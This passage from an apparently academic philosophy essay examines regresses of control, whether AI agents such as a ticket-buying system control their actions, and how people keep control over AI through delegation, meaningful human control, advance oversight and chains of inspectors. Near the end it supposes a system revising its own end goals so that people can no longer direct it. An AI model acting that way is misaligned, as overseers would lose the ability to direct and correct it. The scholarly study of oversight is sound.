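A second option is to accept the regress as harmless. Ross Cameron explains that this would fail if the apple is red *because* it instantiates redness and each relation in the series needs a further one to explain it, since the explanation would never reach anything fundamental. Armstrong suggests reversing the order, so that the later claims all follow from the apple's being red and none of them has to explain it. Steward thinks this is part of the right answer to Bradley, because there is little harm in accepting infinitely many abstract relations. But she does not think it works for actions, which are particular events or something like them. It is implausible that the driver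 performs infinitely many actions whenever she turns the wheel, and even less plausible that each is a separate event in her brain.

Steward therefore prefers to stop the regress at its first step. She adapts a suggestion from David Wiggins and Richard Gaskin that every statement contains an element that joins the others, like the "is" in "the apple is red". In a sentence about an action, the active form of the verb joins them, so nothing further has to connect the driver with her turning of the wheel. Steward agrees with Hornsby's earlier suggestion that we can do no better than to say the action is *hers*. It is hers in the way her gait or character is, rather than in the way her car is.

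If Steward is right, agents do not cause their actions. This does not refute every theory called agent causation, since O'Connor's driver causes her intention, not her action. Steward's argument could be a bigger problem for the reductive view. She thinks we cannot pick out an action without mentioning the agent, so we may have to give up the idea that actions have purely physical descriptions, and the agent will not disappear from a correct account of action.

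Steward's comparison also removes the worry about whether the driver controls her *controlling* of the wheel, and so on without end. We can treat "she controls her controlling of it" as an odd way of repeating that she controls the wheel, which leaves no second achievement to explain.

Steward may have explained why nothing needs to connect an agent with her action, but the problem of control remains, because she has not explained what makes turning a wheel an action when trembling is not. When Davidson's climber trembles, the trembling is his too, and we cannot pick it out without mentioning him. Steward accepts that we cannot tell from grammar alone which sentences are about actions. "I slept the whole night" has an active verb but does not describe an action, and we know this only because we know what sleeping involves.

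### Harmless primitives and failures to explain

A philosopher who leaves something unexplained often calls it a primitive. BonJour describes how easily someone could abuse this freedom by inventing "semi-events", which cause other events but need no causes themselves, to end a regress of causes. He suspects that such moves are always mistaken, but he insists only that anyone who makes one clearly explain what the stopping point is and how it is possible.

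This suggests a test with two parts. We should be able to recognise the primitive in at least some cases without first deciding the question it is supposed to answer, and we should have a reason to stop there that would not justify stopping anywhere we liked. Physicists can treat an electron's charge as basic, and it passes the test because they can measure it and use it to explain how the electron moves in many different conditions. The "sleep-inducing power" of opium in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* fails, because all we know about this power is that opium puts people to sleep.

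Agent causation does better on the second part than on the first. If things are the fundamental causes everywhere in nature, ending the chain with the driver does not make her a special exception. But suppose one driver causes her own intention to turn left, while another driver has the same reasons but her intention is caused only by events in her. Both may feel the same and steer equally well. If the only difference is that the first driver controls her intention, then her causal power explains her control no better than the sleep-inducing power explains sleep. Reid's followers can say that she also has the power to refrain, but they must explain how having that power differs from her action being undetermined. McCann's appeal to spontaneity has the same difficulty.

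It is reasonable for the reductive view to stop at the intention, because we measure success against it. We can also usually find out what a person intends without first deciding whether she controls her movements. The behaviour of the parts and their connections is enough to explain how a heating system controls a room, so the distributed view needs no primitive there. Strawson does not need one either, because he denies that ultimate control is possible. But he still has to distinguish steering from a spasm, and he would probably have to take that distinction from one of the other answers.

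Neither the reductive view nor the distributed view fully explains what makes an aim or a loop *the person's own*. We can recognise ownership in easy cases. The aim of getting home belongs to the driver, and the loop that adjusts her breathing while she sleeps does not. Kelley's case of the mind-reading doctor is harder. If our only reason for saying that the doctor's tap was not part of the patient's agency is that the patient did not control the kick, then ownership fails the test too. It would pass if we could identify ownership without appealing to control, for example by finding out whether the patient knew about the doctor and was relying on him.

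## Whether artificial systems control what they do

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, imagine an AI system that can buy a cinema ticket. Suppose a man tells it to get him a seat for a comedy on Friday evening for no more than £15. The system looks up what is showing in town, reads some reviews, checks its notes on what he has liked before and pays for a seat. Nobody told it which cinema to choose or where to find reviews. As with the driver's left turn, we can ask whether the system controlled the purchase and, if so, through what.

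### From the payment back to the training

At the centre of such a system is a language model, a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text and writes by adding them a piece at a time. The model can't pay for anything by itself. It depends on an ordinary program around it, the runtime, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the two work together:

1. The runtime assembles a text from the man's instruction, the stored notes, a description of each available tool and any results so far.
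2. The model continues this text, often with some reasoning, and ends with a request to use a tool, such as a search for Friday's films.
3. The runtime reads the request and runs the tool.
4. The runtime adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it.

The money left the man's account because the runtime ran the payment tool, which it did because the model had written a request. The model wrote the request because of the text it had received and its weights, the numbers that determine how it continues any text. Training set those numbers. An automatic procedure first adjusts them so that the model predicts human writing better, and may later also reward the model for completing tasks. Engineers chose the writing and the rewards. The chain of causes therefore leads out of the system to the people who built it and the man who uses it.

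Suppose the seat sells out as the system is paying. The tool returns an error, the model requests another search, and the system buys a £13 seat at a different cinema. A fixed script that always requested the same seat might have done as well on a quieter evening, but here it would have failed, like the heater on a timer after somebody opened the window. The system can get the man what he asked for and adjust when conditions change, so in that sense it has some control over whether he gets a ticket.

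The reductive view traces this control to whatever functions as an intention. That can't be the instruction alone, since the same words on paper wouldn't buy a ticket. It would have to be a state of the model that represents the goal and guides what the model writes, and the chain of control could end there. On the distributed view, control belongs to the whole loop of model and tools, because the tools can't choose a film, the model can't pay, and neither could detect that the seat was taken unless results came back.

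The other answers are harder to apply. The chain inside the machine is not endless, because training began on a particular day. A sceptic like Strawson will deny that the system has ultimate control over the purchase, but he will say the same about the man who asked for it. Agent causation requires the system itself to start something, but every step here seems to follow from an earlier one. Some systems use random numbers to choose between likely words, but this would no more make them first causes than random firing in a few brain cells would make a person one.

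### Is the goal what makes the difference?

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggests a way to tell whether a goal controls what a system does. When a committee member raises her arm to vote, her intention controls the movement if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would still have raised her arm with it in other, similar circumstances. The exact state of her brain cells is a worse candidate, because she would have raised her arm even if a few of them had fired differently. For an AI system, we can ask whether variables in its low-level algorithm always control its actions, or whether what it represents and aims at sometimes does. If it sometimes does, List thinks the system can have causal control over its actions.

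Suppose we could find the state in the model that represents the price limit and change it from £15 to £10. If the system then rejected the £13 seat, and kept to the new limit whatever the cinema or the wording of the reviews, its choice would depend on the represented limit.

Some research suggests that language models contain representations. List mentions work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that models had learned representations of places and times that stayed stable when the prompts varied. But representing the world is different from having a goal, and a model can contain a representation that does not steer its actions.

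Some evidence also makes List's second condition harder to meet. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, seemingly superficial changes to the layout of a prompt or the description of a tool can alter what these systems do, even when the meaning of the task stays the same. Suppose we ran the cinema task 100 times with the same instruction, varying only the layout of the tool descriptions, and the system bought a suitable ticket 55 times. By Shepherd's measure, its control across those circumstances would be 0.55. If it bought one 98 times, we would have much better reason to say that the goal determined what the system did.

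We can't tell why a model made a choice by reading its own reasoning. It may write that it chose a cinema because the seats were cheap when something else determined the choice, and *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that such explanations can be rationalisations after the fact. Davidson faced the same problem with a driver who has two reasons for turning left and acts on only one. To find out whether the price mattered, we would have to change it and see what the system does.

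List would treat a system that seems to have a goal as a choice-making agent only if this explained its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. We can describe a chess computer as choosing the move it considers best, but we can also describe it as following a rule that leads from each position to the next. Since the second description is adequate and arguably simpler, he sees no need to treat the computer as making choices.

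List treats a successful explanation only as evidence of a capacity, just as successful explanations in terms of gravity are evidence that gravity exists. On his view, then, agency doesn't depend on how clever the observer is, even though someone who understood every weight in the model might not need to mention goals. He could add that changing the represented price limit would change the purchase whether or not anyone needed to know about the limit. But turning the dial on a heating system also changes the room's temperature. Difference-making therefore can't by itself separate agents from thermostats, so List also needs his requirement that an agent have states like beliefs and desires.

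### Prediction on one side, control on the other

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* finds an important difference between these systems and brains. In a brain, the parts that predict are not functionally separate from the parts that control muscles, store memories and process the senses. Fast circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem keep a person upright and breathing, other circuits help select actions, and the cortex influences all of these with its predictions. Brains predict because prediction helps them control behaviour. A language model first learns to predict from records people have left, and engineers add the means of control afterwards.

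The title refers to the boundary between the model and the runtime, by analogy with Descartes' division between mind and body. Only text and structured requests can cross this boundary. For example, if the model's calculations contain uncertainty about whether the man would enjoy a film, the runtime can take account of this only if the model writes it down. The runtime also controls which tools the model may use, how often to retry a failed payment and when to stop. This control is "exogenous", meaning it lies outside the model.

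However, the stopping rule is part of the system even though it is outside the model, just as a thermometer is part of a heating system. The contrast with brains is therefore a good reason not to say that the *model* controls the purchase, but it doesn't count against the view that the loop does.

The boundary may still make the loop less effective. A model that has learned mostly from written records may describe fluently how to book a ticket but recover badly when a payment fails halfway through, because it has little experience of the consequences. Developers increasingly reward models for the outcomes of long sequences of tool use. A model trained this way can acquire its own habits about when to stop, what to save and how to recover, so some control moves from the runtime into the model.

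### The thermostat and the engineers who built it

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a causal test for agents in *Discovering Agents*. They said that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider.

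They illustrate the test with a mouse looking for cheese on ice. The mouse can go left or right. It goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The first row of the table shows the mouse's chances in this case, and the other rows show what happens if we change where the cheese usually is or how the ice behaves.

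| Chance of going the chosen way | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that learns of either change should switch from right to left. If we make its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, it will stop adjusting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

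Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on whenever the room is below 20 degrees, and someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit. At 19 degrees the thermostat switches the unit on, and because the room only gets colder, the unit stays on. The thermostat can't adapt to the change, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooling unit, they would have wired the thermostat the other way round, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

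Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for systems that learn by trial and reward. The training process passes the test because it would produce a different policy if the environment were different, but the finished policy is frozen and so in general does not pass. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The words "in general" matter for the ticket system. Suppose the cinema's website has mixed up its buttons, so that "cancel" confirms a booking and "confirm" cancels it. The model's weights stay the same, but the website reports the cancellation in text, and a capable model may work out that it should press the other button. We could also tell it about the mix-up. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when they learn about such changes, and are easy to inform in ordinary language.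 If a running system also adjusts reliably when we inform it, it seems to pass the test for changes of this kind, even with frozen weights. But its adjustment lasts only as long as the text or the stored notes do.

Failing the test also doesn't show that a system lacks control. The old thermostat kept the room near 20 degrees when someone opened a window, although it could not have coped with a reversed heater. The verdict about the creation process may be too generous. Evolution would have given people different reflexes if their bodies had worked differently, but people still don't control a knee jerk.

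Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object to tests that model agents from the outside. They think predicting what a system will do is different from explaining the mechanism by which it starts to act. This objection is only partly fair to Kenton and colleagues, who intervene on a system rather than only observing it, but their test leaves open what inside the system produces the adjustment.

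Ohmura and colleagues hold that explaining how an action starts means stopping a regress. We can trace a movement back from the muscles to the motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, but it is unclear where to stop. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent-determinism". At the last level, a higher level of the system changes its beliefs and desires according to its own laws, which the laws of the lower level do not determine. The new desires then set targets for feedback control of the body. They say this higher level plays the role of the "I".

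This is probably the clearest account of what a defender of agent causation might require of a machine. The ticket system has little of what the account requires, since it only pursues a goal and switches between smaller ones along the way. But if engineers built a system with the extra level and wrote its laws, anyone who thinks a system must control the sources of its control would object that the machine did not choose those laws. Those who reject that requirement need another reason to deny that the simpler system controls its purchase.

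### Seven capacities and an aim from outside

Chai and Railton list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees, rather than drawing a line between agents and everything else. They count even a sponge larva as a limited kind of agent, because it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. The ticket system has most of the seven capacities to a greater degree than the larva does.

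| Capacity | In the ticket system |
|---|---|
| Representation | It keeps track of the films, the prices and the tools it can use |
| Goal-directedness | It works towards an end goal that the man supplied |
| Expectation | It estimates which film he would enjoy |
| Decision-making | It selects one showing over the others |
| Planning and self-monitoring | It compares prices before paying and checks that the payment worked |
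| Learning | It saves notes for next time, though its weights usually stay the same |
| Autonomy | It does all this without the man's help |

Chai and Railton observe that, for now, people mostly set the goals of AI systems from outside. A passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and the taxi's freedom is limited to working out how to get there. It is tempting to conclude that such systems don't really control anything:

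1. Engineers and users gave the system its aims.
2. The system had no control over which aims it received.
3. Aims give a system control over what it does only if it controls those aims.
4. So the system does not control anything it does.

The first two steps are roughly true, although training can also produce aims that nobody intended. But the conclusion also requires step 3, which applies the transfer principle to aims. If we reject that principle, the ticket system may control its purchase through an aim it didn't choose, as a frog controls the strike of its tongue.

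If we accept step 3, the argument also applies to people. The driver did not choose her first values, from which her present ones grew, so by step 3 she does not control the car either. List points out that nobody could control everything that shaped their personality, and that a judge who asks whether someone freely broke a contract doesn't require such control.

Someone might try to exempt people by changing step 3 to say that aims don't give control when *another agent* supplied them. But when a passenger asks a human taxi driver to go to the station, the driver still controls the taxi. It is true that she can refuse the fare, but she would refuse because of other aims, and her parents and teachers helped to give her those. (Stories about manipulation like Professor Plum's raise a harder question about whether someone is to blame, but they don't show that a manipulated man can't steer.)

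Someone can give a system an aim without controlling how the system pursues it. AlphaZero's developers gave it the aim of winning at games such as chess and Go, and it learned by playing against itself. According to Chai and Railton, it played better as the developers removed human input, and it made entirely new moves. The developers had decided what counted as winning, but they could not have controlled moves they had never thought of.

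### Who corrects the aims?

A better case for a difference between people and current AI systems concerns whether they change their aims after being given them. A driver on her way to dinner may see an accident, stop to help and give up on dinner. If she keeps missing dinner because of work, she may decide that her job matters less to her than she thought. The ticket system can drop a plan, but getting the ticket usually remains its end goal until the run is over. Chai and Railton say that natural agents form and modify their end goals as well as their plans. They suggest that this makes natural agents more flexible, because fixed responses work well only when circumstances keep recurring.

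The driver and the ticket system also differ in what happens after a mistake. If a near miss frightens the driver, she will probably drive more carefully next week. If the ticket system wastes the man's money, it may save a note about it, but its weights will change only if engineers retrain it. So the driver mostly corrects her own dispositions, while the system's are largely corrected by the company that built it. This is why the test Kenton and colleagues propose favours the training process over the finished policy. The driver will also suffer if she pursues her aims badly, whereas nothing happens to the system if the man misses his film.

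This argument does not need the transfer principle, since it doesn't matter that someone else supplied the aims. Children get most of their aims from adults but later start to correct them. Chai and Railton report that from the age of three or four, children in a range of cultures begin to resist requests they consider harmful or unfair.

However, the argument shows only that the ticket system has less control over its *aims*, and it can still control the purchase. The difference is also one of degree. A system that refuses to pay with a stolen card is weighing the man's instruction against another of its aims, even though training supplied that aim too. Chai and Railton also mention recent methods that let a model adapt while it is in use. If those methods changed a system's end goals in response to experience, the contrast with people would be much weaker.

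### Which thing would be the agent?

So far, "the system" has meant the model, runtime, tools and notes working together. Treating the model alone as the agent is harder, because thousands of copies may run at once from the same weights. One copy might be booking a seat for the man while another cancels a booking for someone else, so it makes more sense to attribute each aim to a particular run than to the weights. The weights are more like the training shared by taxi drivers who went to the same school.

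List thinks that free will, where an AI system has it, belongs to the whole system and not to the computer, just as a person's free will belongs to her and not to her brain. This fits the ticket system well, but it doesn't tell us where the system ends. By the test based on Bateson's circuits, the cinema's website would also be part of the system, because the system's purchases change the seating plan and the seating plan changes what the system buys. As with the tree and the axe, we need the aim to explain why the website isn't part of the agent, since the website has no part in wanting the man to see a comedy.

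Perhaps the person working with an artificial system is part of the agent too. The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks we should see what such systems do as a collaboration in which people initiate, supervise and manage the work. Christian List replies that a system which acts only when prompted can still be an agent while it is active, much as a hibernating animal is an agent whose agency is dormant for the winter. This answers the point about initiating well. Supervision does not seem to remove control either, since a learner driver controls the car while her instructor watches.

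Sometimes the best candidate for being in control is a group. Chai and Railton describe systems in which several specialised AI agents tackle a problem together by communicating, delegating tasks and giving feedback. They say that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. A corporation doesn't need a unified mind to own property that belongs to none of its members, outlive them all or pay a fine. Chai and Railton also warn that groups of AI agents can have effects that don't appear when we test each agent alone. List cites Kendy Hess's view that a corporation can respond to reasons through mechanisms of its own, though some people suspect that outside forces entirely control corporations.

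Copies of the same model do not necessarily form a group. If twenty copies are buying tickets for twenty different people, they may compete for the last seat. But suppose twenty copies work for one man and share their notes. If one fails, another takes over its search, and if he lowers the price limit, they all change course. It is reasonable to say that this group has an aim.

The method Kenton and colleagues propose would give a similar answer, because it assigns decisions to the same agent when they respond to connected goals. It assumes that decisions with unconnected goals belong to different agents, since no experiment of this kind could show otherwise. The twenty cooperating copies would therefore count as one agent. But two surgeons who are operating together and care only about saving their patient might also count as one agent, and each of them still controls her own hands. Likewise,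 the group of copies could control whether the man gets his ticket while one copy controls whether the payment goes through.

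## Whether people can control artificial systems

A man who tells an AI system to buy him a cinema ticket controls the purchase through his instruction, which works only because a company trained the model and connected it to a payment tool. People at the company read records of what the system does, and a regulator may check on the company. At each point somebody controls one thing by controlling another, so human control over an artificial system is derivative.

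The answers to the regress differ over what people need in order to control an artificial system. On the foundational view, someone must make a choice that she controls in its own right, and the system must carry it out. The reductive view requires only that people's aims steer the system in the right way, wherever those aims came from. A defender of the distributed view would look for a feedback loop in which people find out what the system has done and can correct it. A sceptic like Strawson thinks no chain from person to system could give anyone ultimate control.

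### What engineers call controllable

Engineers often start with the narrower question of whether a system's inputs can bring it to any state they choose. They describe the state as a list of numbers, *x*, and in the simplest case its rate of change is *Ax* + *Bu*, where *u* is the input, the matrix *A* describes how the state changes by itself, and the matrix *B* describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if, from any starting state, some input over time brings it to any other state in a finite time.

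Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out a test for controllability that doesn't require trying every input. For a state with two numbers and a single input, we write *B* and *AB* side by side as the columns of a matrix. The system is controllable if the matrix has rank 2, meaning that neither column is a multiple of the other, and is not controllable otherwise.

Suppose the rows of *A* are (0, 1) and (0, 0). Then the second number sets how fast the first changes, and the second stays the same unless an input changes it.

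| What the input changes directly | *B* | *AB* | Rank | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second number | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | Yes |
| The first number | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | No |

The first row could describe a cart on a straight track, with its position as the first number and its speed as the second. The motor changes the speed directly and the position through the speed. To move the cart 9 metres and leave it at rest, an operator can accelerate at 1 metre per second per second for three seconds and then brake at the same rate for three more.

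The second row could describe a boat on a river, with its position as the first number and the speed of the current as the second. The engine moves the boat but can't change the current, so the system fails the test. Yet the skipper can bring the boat to any jetty and hold it there by running the engine against the current. The cart passes the test, and its operator can get it to the 5-metre mark at 3 metres per second, but she can't keep it in that state because it is moving. Controllability is therefore different from the power to bring something into line with an aim and keep it there.

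A chain can also fail the test even if each of its parts passes on its own. If one dial sets the speed of two trolleys, an operator can bring either trolley to any position, but the distance between them never changes. Someone who sends the same instruction to many identical copies of an AI system may have a similar problem if she needs them to do different things.

The test takes the input as given. If an intruder seizes the cart's remote control, *A* and *B* stay the same and the cart is as controllable as before, though now the intruder is the one who can control it. We could treat the operator as part of a larger system and describe how her instructions depend on her manager's, but the manager's instructions would then be the input, and the same question would arise about them. (Nobody has equations this simple for how instructions change what a language model does, so for AI systems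 even the engineers' question is hard to answer.)

### What someone keeps after delegating

*Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge 2010) presents a logic in which control depends on who holds each input. We can think of the inputs as switches, each belonging to exactly one agent, who can set it or give it to someone else. An agent *controls* a result if, with everyone else's switches left as they are, she can make it happen and can also prevent it. Nobody controls the result "it is raining or it is not raining", since nobody could make that false.

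Suppose there are two switches. One orders the cinema ticket and the other unlocks the man's bank card, and he gets the ticket only if both are on. He holds both switches at first, then gives the order switch to the ticket system and keeps the card switch.

| The system's setting of the order switch | What the man can do alone | Does he control the purchase? |
|---|---|---|
| On | Buy the ticket by unlocking the card, or prevent the purchase by locking it | Yes |
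| Off | Only prevent the purchase | No |

Before he delegated, the man could bring about the purchase by himself. Now he can always prevent it but needs the system's help to bring it about. If either switch had been enough to buy a ticket, he could always get one but could not always prevent the system from buying one. The control he keeps therefore depends on how his switch combines with the one he gave away.

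In the first row, the man controls the purchase although he doesn't control the order switch on which it depends. Van der Hoek and colleagues observe the same pattern in statements joined by "and". An agent can control whether two things are both true while controlling only one of them, because the other "happens" to be true. The man's case fits the restricted principle that whatever someone uses as a means must respond to her aim, because his means is the card lock, which does respond to him. But he controls the purchase only as long as the system leaves its order switch on.

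In the basic version of the logic, only the current holder can give a switch away, so the man cannot take his back once the system has it. He could turn it off before handing it over, but the system could then turn it on again. Van der Hoek and colleagues point out that people often let someone choose for them without letting that person pass the power to anyone else. They sketch an extension that separates the power to set a switch from the power to decide who holds it. If the man keeps the power to decide who holds the order switch, he can take it back whenever he likes.

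We could add a third level, for deciding who has the power to reassign switches, and then a fourth. But with any finite number of levels, somebody holds the top one, and the model doesn't explain how she got it. Van der Hoek and colleagues also prove that no group smaller than everyone together controls anything under every possible distribution of switches, so control in this logic always depends on which switches the agents happen to hold. A defender of the reductive view can accept this, because the man needs the card switch to prevent the purchase, but he doesn't need to have controlled how he got it.

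### Setting goals and getting them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that warnings about humanity losing control because of AI rarely explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and nobody who plays the lottery without cheating controls whether they win, because they can't do so reliably.

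They define control in terms of what people can get done, with influence over other things only a means to that. A farmer who has a good harvest but can't cook will still go hungry. To be in control, a person or organisation must be able to replace goals that fail and must have a feedback loop with enough capacity to cope with disturbances. If any parts pursue their own goals, those goals must also fit well enough with the goals of the whole.

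Control in this sense is relative to who has it and at what level. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time, while its drivers control how they brake and unload. If one driver loses control of a truck, the company may still get the parcels delivered by sending another. People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when a court receives so much AI-generated fake evidence that its judges can no longer reliably reach sound verdicts. They might also keep control over something they care about, such as the food supply, without controlling each AI system involved in it.

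Chin and colleagues consider the more sceptical view of Watson and Brezovec, who argue that an outsider cannot command a political or social system but only disturb it, and that the system will respond in its own way. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who observes how a system works, and shapes its conditions so that it reliably goes where she wants, controls it in the sense that matters. Their reply seems right about the delivery company, which steers its drivers with bonuses and schedules. It is harder to assess for a government, because Chin and colleagues let context determine what counts as reliable, and a low enough standard would let almost any government claim to be in control.

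Chin and colleagues define control as setting and getting goals, but they don't require people to set themselves the goal of setting those goals. That requirement would restart the regress, because each goal would need an earlier one. They say that people's goals depend on beliefs and values that they may never have consciously chosen. Their account stops the regress in the same way as the reductive view, by allowing uncontrolled values to give someone control.

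The definition has more trouble with manipulation. In one of their examples, a man watches extreme videos until he quits his job and joins an extremist group. They count this as a failure if his new goals are unattainable or threaten his higher-level ones. But the videos might also have changed his highest ideals, so that everything he wants fits together and he usually gets it. He would then be in control by the definition, like the woman who woke up with a coherent set of implanted values. Since control is relative to who has it, we could say the man he used to be has lost it, but we would then have to decide whose goals matter without help from the definition.

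### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask for a closer connection between a system and particular people. On their account, which Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, meaningful human control has two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so it would behave differently if those reasons were different.
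- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to take moral responsibility for it.

The first condition resembles the restricted principle about means. The second sounds like the foundational view because it requires a person at the end of the chain. But she doesn't have to be the first cause of anything or to have controlled how she acquired her reasons.

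A system can respond to some of a person's reasons but not others. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish reasons close to an action, such as a reason to brake now, from more distant ones, such as a plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car could yield to every pedestrian and still fail to follow the plan.

Herman Veluwenkamp adds that the system should track *good* reasons, not just any that move the person in charge. But he also argues that if some good reasons are reasons for everybody, a system that tracks them doesn't respond to one person more than another, so we can't use tracking to identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons come with a role. The head of a research group has a reason to make time for her students because she supervises them. This helps, but two people can supervise the same students. If only one of them can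 change the system's instructions, she surely has more control over it, even though the system tracks reasons that both of them have.

### Oversight in advance

Baum and colleagues describe the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. If she approved each reply, the secretary would save her little time. If she only occasionally reviewed overall patterns, she could miss what mattered or find out too late. Baum and colleagues therefore propose that she exercise most of her control before and after the secretary acts.

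She first writes what they call a normative agenda, which covers the secretary's purposes, what it may and may not do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a case back to her. After the secretary has worked for a while, she reads the records and revises the agenda. Suppose that in one week the secretary declines 12 of 15 requests from students and 3 of 15 from journalists. Each refusal may have a good explanation, since students tend to ask at short notice, when the diary is already full. She sees only from the pattern that she cares about supervision in a way she never wrote down. She adds this to the agenda and checks the records again the following week.

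For this to work, the agenda has to express reasons that can outweigh one another, because a fixed list of rules would miss unforeseen exceptions. The records must be short and clear enough for a person to read, and revisions must reach the system before it has done much more work. If a system can't meet these conditions, Baum and colleagues think nobody should yet use it where the risks are high.

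Baum and colleagues also argue that the head of the group must answer for harm within her role even when she did nothing wrong. Suppose a confidential draft leaks in a way nobody could have foreseen. David Shoemaker would object that she had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Baum and colleagues adopt Kiener's reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against leaks in general. Answering for the leak doesn't make her blameworthy, because she may be able to justify or excuse what she did.

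This identifies who owes an explanation, but that person need not be in control. A university could name the head of the group as responsible but never let her change the secretary's instructions. Baum and colleagues recognise that agendas and inspections could likewise become a ritual that creates only an illusion of control. They insist that she actually inspect and revise, and that the secretary's behaviour change when the agenda does.

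Even then, part of her agenda repeats constraints that other people wrote, because her university has a data policy and her funder insists on confidentiality. This would threaten her control over the secretary if the full transfer principle were true, but on the restricted principle it doesn't, provided the secretary responds to what she writes. But if she dislikes the funder's confidentiality clause and includes it only because she must, the secretary is tracking the funder's reasons through her on that point, and some of the control belongs to the funder.

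### Who oversees the overseers?

The people who check an AI system may themselves be careless or dishonest, so it is natural to want someone to check them. This can become a regress:

1. People control the system only if a reliable overseer checks it.
2. An overseer is reliable only if another reliable overseer checks her.
3. There are only finitely many overseers, and they can't make one another reliable by checking in a circle.
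4. So people do not control the system.

Step 2 is the weakest. An inspector might be reliable because she is honest and knows her job, just as a thermometer can be accurate before anyone has tested it. The chain can then start with her as a trusted person, and she needs no special power like the one Reid described. However, she can be reliable without our having good reason to think so. If we ask how we know that she is honest, we return to the regress of justification, which is harder to stop. That may be why the regress of overseers seems more troubling than the one about the driver's intention. The driver can steer by an intention that nobody has vetted, but it would be reckless to rely on an inspector we know nothing about.

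A chain of oversight can work without a perfect overseer at the end. If each inspector misses 10 per cent of a system's faults, and their mistakes are independent, three inspectors together will miss about 0.1 per cent. But if 5 per cent of the faults are of a kind that no inspector can recognise, and each inspector misses 10 per cent of the rest, still independently, three inspectors will miss about 5.1 per cent, and adding more can't bring that below 5 per cent.

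| Inspectors | Faults missed if mistakes are independent | Faults missed with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 5.1% |

In the last column, even a thousand inspectors would miss 5 per cent of the faults. A second inspector with different training would help more than adding more inspectors who all learned from the same manual.

Mutual checks can work without anyone at the top, but only if people do more than rely on each other's approval. If two auditors each sign a report only because the other has signed it, they could approve anything, just as any value solved the equations in the model where each part passed all its control to the other. If both auditors also read the records for themselves, each can catch the other's mistakes. Auditors who are all corrupt won't become honest by checking each other, so somebody has to be honest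 to begin with. It need not always be the same person, and nobody has to know in advance who it will be.

Van der Hoek and colleagues describe an arrangement that divides power in this way. A server and two clients share two switches. The server always holds one and a client holds the other, though they sometimes swap. The server can therefore always prevent both switches from being on, and the clients can always make sure that at least one is. This balance survives any number of swaps, and no one is in charge of it. But it depends on a rule for swapping, which none of the three enforces. If a client gave up its switch without getting the server's in return, the server would hold both and the clients would have no power left.

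Constitutions have a similar weakness, because they work only while enough people keep to them. Chin and colleagues say that a democratic society needs ways to correct its own mistakes, such as frequent elections and a procedure for removing leaders who undermine it. Voters can then oversee the government that oversees the companies. But the companies' systems also help choose what voters read, which could weaken this circuit of oversight, much as a heater that blows warm air straight onto the thermometer brings the reading to 20 degrees while the room stays cold.

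### Does a system's control over itself compete with ours?

In the logic of switches, two agents can control the same result even if they share no switches. When both switches are on, the man and the system each control the purchase by the definition, because either could stop it or let it go ahead. Control is therefore not a fixed quantity, though it can seem like one because the man loses the order switch when the system gains it.

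They do compete over a stricter kind of control, the power to guarantee a result whatever the other does. If the man could guarantee that he gets a ticket, the system could not guarantee that he doesn't. With one switch each, either can guarantee that there will be no purchase, but neither can guarantee that there will be one. This matters to the man only if he and the system ever want different things.

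A system that governs itself well is usually easier for a person to direct when their aims agree. The ticket system is more useful to the man if it sticks to his price limit however a website words its offers. Chin and colleagues mention what Di Nucci calls the control paradox, in which someone must give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one. A manager who dictates every step to a researcher may never get the solution she hired him to find. But Chin and colleagues also see a drawback, because the freedom that lets a driver get around a closed road also gives him more ways to depart from the company's plans.

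The conflict is most serious over end goals. A passenger has less control over a taxi if the driver can refuse to go where he asks, though he may be glad that she can refuse if he asks her to drive through a flood. If a system could revise its own end goals, people could no longer direct it just by giving it a goal, and would have to rely on it to keep treating their wishes as reasons.

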